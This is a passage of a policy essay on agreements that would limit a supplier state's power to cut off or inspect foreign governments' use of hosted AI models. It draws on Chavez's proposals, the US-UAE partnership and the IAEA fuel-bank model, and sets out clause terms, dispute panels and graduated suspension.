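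Papers on benefit-sharing deal more directly with access. A 2025 paper by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, published by the research institute GovAI, discusses sharing computing power and other resources, widening access to AI systems and sharing the profits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2024 paper on voice and access examines how countries outside the leading group could get both the technology and a say in its governance. Both papers explain why access matters and what states might share, but neither drafts terms on query confidentiality or on when a supplier state may end the service.

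The United States and the United Arab Emirates have gone further in practice. Their AI Acceleration Partnership includes security standards, audits and joint oversight, most of which protect American technology from diversion. In return, the Trump administration has promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keep to the security terms. After the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad".

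But Chavez notes that the promise covers chips, not a hosted model such as Fable 5, and that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-offs. In June the Emirates, like everyone else, learned about the restrictions on Anthropic's models. In his account of the partnership, Chavez mentions no limit on American access to Emirati queries. The Emirates could also offer money, energy and sites for huge data centres, which a small ministry elsewhere can't.

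The American AI Exports Program is the most obvious place for such promises. It bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies and partners. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) lists benefits for selected participants, including faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit and help from American diplomats. These benefits make a sale easier but don't protect the buyer afterwards. A technology industry source told Axios that the June order would make foreign customers more reluctant to commit to American products.

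The best existing American promise on disclosure is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022 to support transfers of personal data from the EU. It requires electronic surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and created a special court to review complaints. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the resulting data-transfer arrangement in 2025, and an appeal was pending in July 2026. But the order protects individuals much better than foreign governments, because the special court handles complaints about individuals' personal data and the order lists learning about a foreign government's intentions among the legitimate reasons for surveillance.

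Germany sought a broader promise, a "no-spy" agreement, after the Snowden leaks suggested that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The United States refused. President Obama instead announced in 2014 that his government wouldn't monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. His promise didn't cover their ministries.

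### Chavez's proposed limits

Chavez, who has held senior policy posts at Google and Microsoft, proposes rules for both cut-off and disclosure. The rules would apply to allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments, and focus on systems whose failure would harm the public.

Under his rules, Washington could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing model weights, a serious security breach or prohibited military or intelligence use. It would normally have to give notice, cite its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem. Slower service or a supervised handover would come before a full cut-off, and essential public services would keep running. Washington could act faster in an emergency. Current export rules give partners far less protection, since the government can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

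Under his rule for orders against a whole model, which responds to the events of June, the government would have to justify the order's breadth and choose the narrowest version that dealt with the danger. But in June Anthropic had no quick way to separate allied users from others, so a narrower order might also have shut everyone out. Suppliers would therefore need to verify partner governments' accounts in advance. The exemption of 26 June worked roughly like this, by naming organisations instead of checking each user's nationality.

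For criminal investigations, Chavez wants American officials to seek a foreign government's data from that government first, or through official channels, with notice and a chance to object. This proposal would protect a ministry substantially better than the CLOUD Act does. The Justice Department's 2017 guidance already favours asking the customer first.

His plan for foreign intelligence is weaker. Advance notice would defeat the purpose of spying, so he proposes writing the safeguards of Executive Order 14086 into law. That would make the protection more durable for ordinary people, but a ministry would still be a legitimate target.

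The most obvious objection, which Chavez acknowledges, is that a later administration could revoke the promises. The powers to cut off service and obtain data are mostly in permanent statutes, but an administration can quickly withdraw limits set by an executive order or an export programme. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, then introduced a voluntary version of its safety reviews in June 2026.

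Chavez would start with promises in individual export deals and ask Congress to turn the successful ones into law. In the meantime, he expects that repeating the commitments publicly will make them harder to reverse. That is plausible for the Emirates, which could take their investment elsewhere, but a government with less to offer would have trouble retaliating.

A statute would be much more secure than an executive order, though Congress could repeal it or pass a conflicting one, as it did with Tarapur. A treaty is less secure than it looks, because later American legislation can override it in American courts. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

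The United States once made a promise harder to break by changing the technology. Until 2000, it deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. In 2007, it committed to building future satellites without that capability, which would make it harder for a later president to resume the practice. Even so, Europe continued to build Galileo, its own navigation system.

### What a clause could contain

An agreement between two governments could combine the IAEA's sequence of steps with Chavez's limits. Each term is much more likely to hold if the other side would notice a breach. A cut-off is obvious, but a ministry may never learn that an intelligence agency has copied its queries, and a supplier may never learn that its model was used to compile a file on journalists.

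| Term | What it would provide | How a recipient in bad faith could get around it | How a supplier state in bad faith could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A list of offices and the work each may do | Describe surveillance as ordinary case work | Read the list narrowly and treat routine police work as a breach |
| Forbidden uses | A list of acts, forbidden whatever the stated purpose | Do the work on an open-weight model | Allege a breach that the ministry can disprove only by opening its files |
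| Who may see what | Plaintext for the ministry and a dispute panel; alerts for the supplier; neither for the supplier state | Delete or alter the log | Collect the queries secretly |
| Customer-first disclosure | Investigators ask the ministry before the supplier | Destroy the evidence once warned | Use intelligence powers instead of a warrant |
| Alerts | Category and severity, sent to the ministry and the supplier | Close each alert without investigating | Make the supplier add categories that interest its spies |
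| Dispute panel | A neutral body reads disputed text and gives a verdict | Delay access or intimidate witnesses | Refuse to appoint members or ignore the verdict |
| Graduated suspension | Notice, time to respond, partial suspension, then cut-off | Use the waiting time to finish the forbidden work | Declare an emergency and skip the steps |

As India's case shows, the list of forbidden uses should avoid words such as "peaceful" or "lawful" that the recipient can interpret alone. It could forbid ministries to compile information on a named journalist, lawyer or opposition politician unless a judge had approved it for that person. The panel could then check the names in flagged queries against a list of court orders, which is much easier than inferring an official's motives from a table of travel dates. This works only where judges can refuse a minister's request. Elsewhere, the agreement could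 require approval from the panel itself, but few governments would let foreigners authorise their police work.

A list of permitted uses helps honest ministries most, because it protects them if a supplier changes its policy or a supplier state suddenly objects to using AI for border control. The list should be broad, with few exclusions, since any task it omits could become a pretext for suspending access.

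The disclosure rules must cover voluntary sharing as well as court orders. Otherwise, an alert about the interior ministry could reach Washington through the kind of cooperation Anthropic promised in June. An exception for imminent attacks would be reasonable if the supplier told the panel each time it used the exception.

Customer-first disclosure is risky when the ministry is a suspect. If American investigators believe that an official took a bribe, warning the ministry may also warn the official. To limit this risk, the ministry could be required to place a sealed copy of the relevant log with the panel within 24 hours. This would cause an honest ministry little trouble while leaving a dishonest one little time to tamper with records. No similar rule works against secret collection by the supplier state, because the ministry can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The supplier state's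 promise therefore has to be backed by a technical design that leaves the supplier with no readable log for an agency to demand.

Each side could appoint one member of the dispute panel, and those two could choose a chair from a third country. The agreement must also prevent a government from blocking the panel by refusing to take part. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. An outside authority, such as the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, should fill any seat left empty for two weeks. The panel would read the disputed queries in the ministry's building and report only its verdict. If the ministry refused entry, the panel could treat the refusal as a breach.

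Graduated suspension protects honest recipients but exposes other people to some harm. Suppose the ministry has 14 days to answer an allegation and the panel has another 30 to decide. At 20 forbidden queries a day, the ministry could send 880 more before any penalty, probably enough to finish the file. The supplier could reduce that harm by immediately suspending only the suspected office. If 50 of the ministry's 5,000 officials work there, the other officials' 990,000 daily queries could continue.

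A supplier state acting in bad faith would call every suspension an emergency. The agreement could make emergency suspensions lapse after seven days unless the panel renewed them, and forbid a second one on the same facts. This rule might have shortened the June shutdown, since the worldwide ban lasted 18 days. The rule would still depend on the supplier state's cooperation, because the panel can't order Anthropic to disobey the Commerce Department.

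The recipient therefore needs a backup in case the supplier state breaks its word. For nuclear fuel, the IAEA has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019, and a member in good standing can buy from it if political events cut off its normal supply. For AI, a trustee in a third country could hold an encrypted copy of the model, with enough hardware to run it, and start serving the ministry if the supplier state cut off access without an agreed reason. The supplier would worry about theft, and the copy would need regular updates. The June letter also covered transfers between foreign countries and within them, so a trustee that obeyed American export law would have needed a licence to start the service. Washington would have to grant that licence when it signed the agreement, and give up its power to revoke it without notice.
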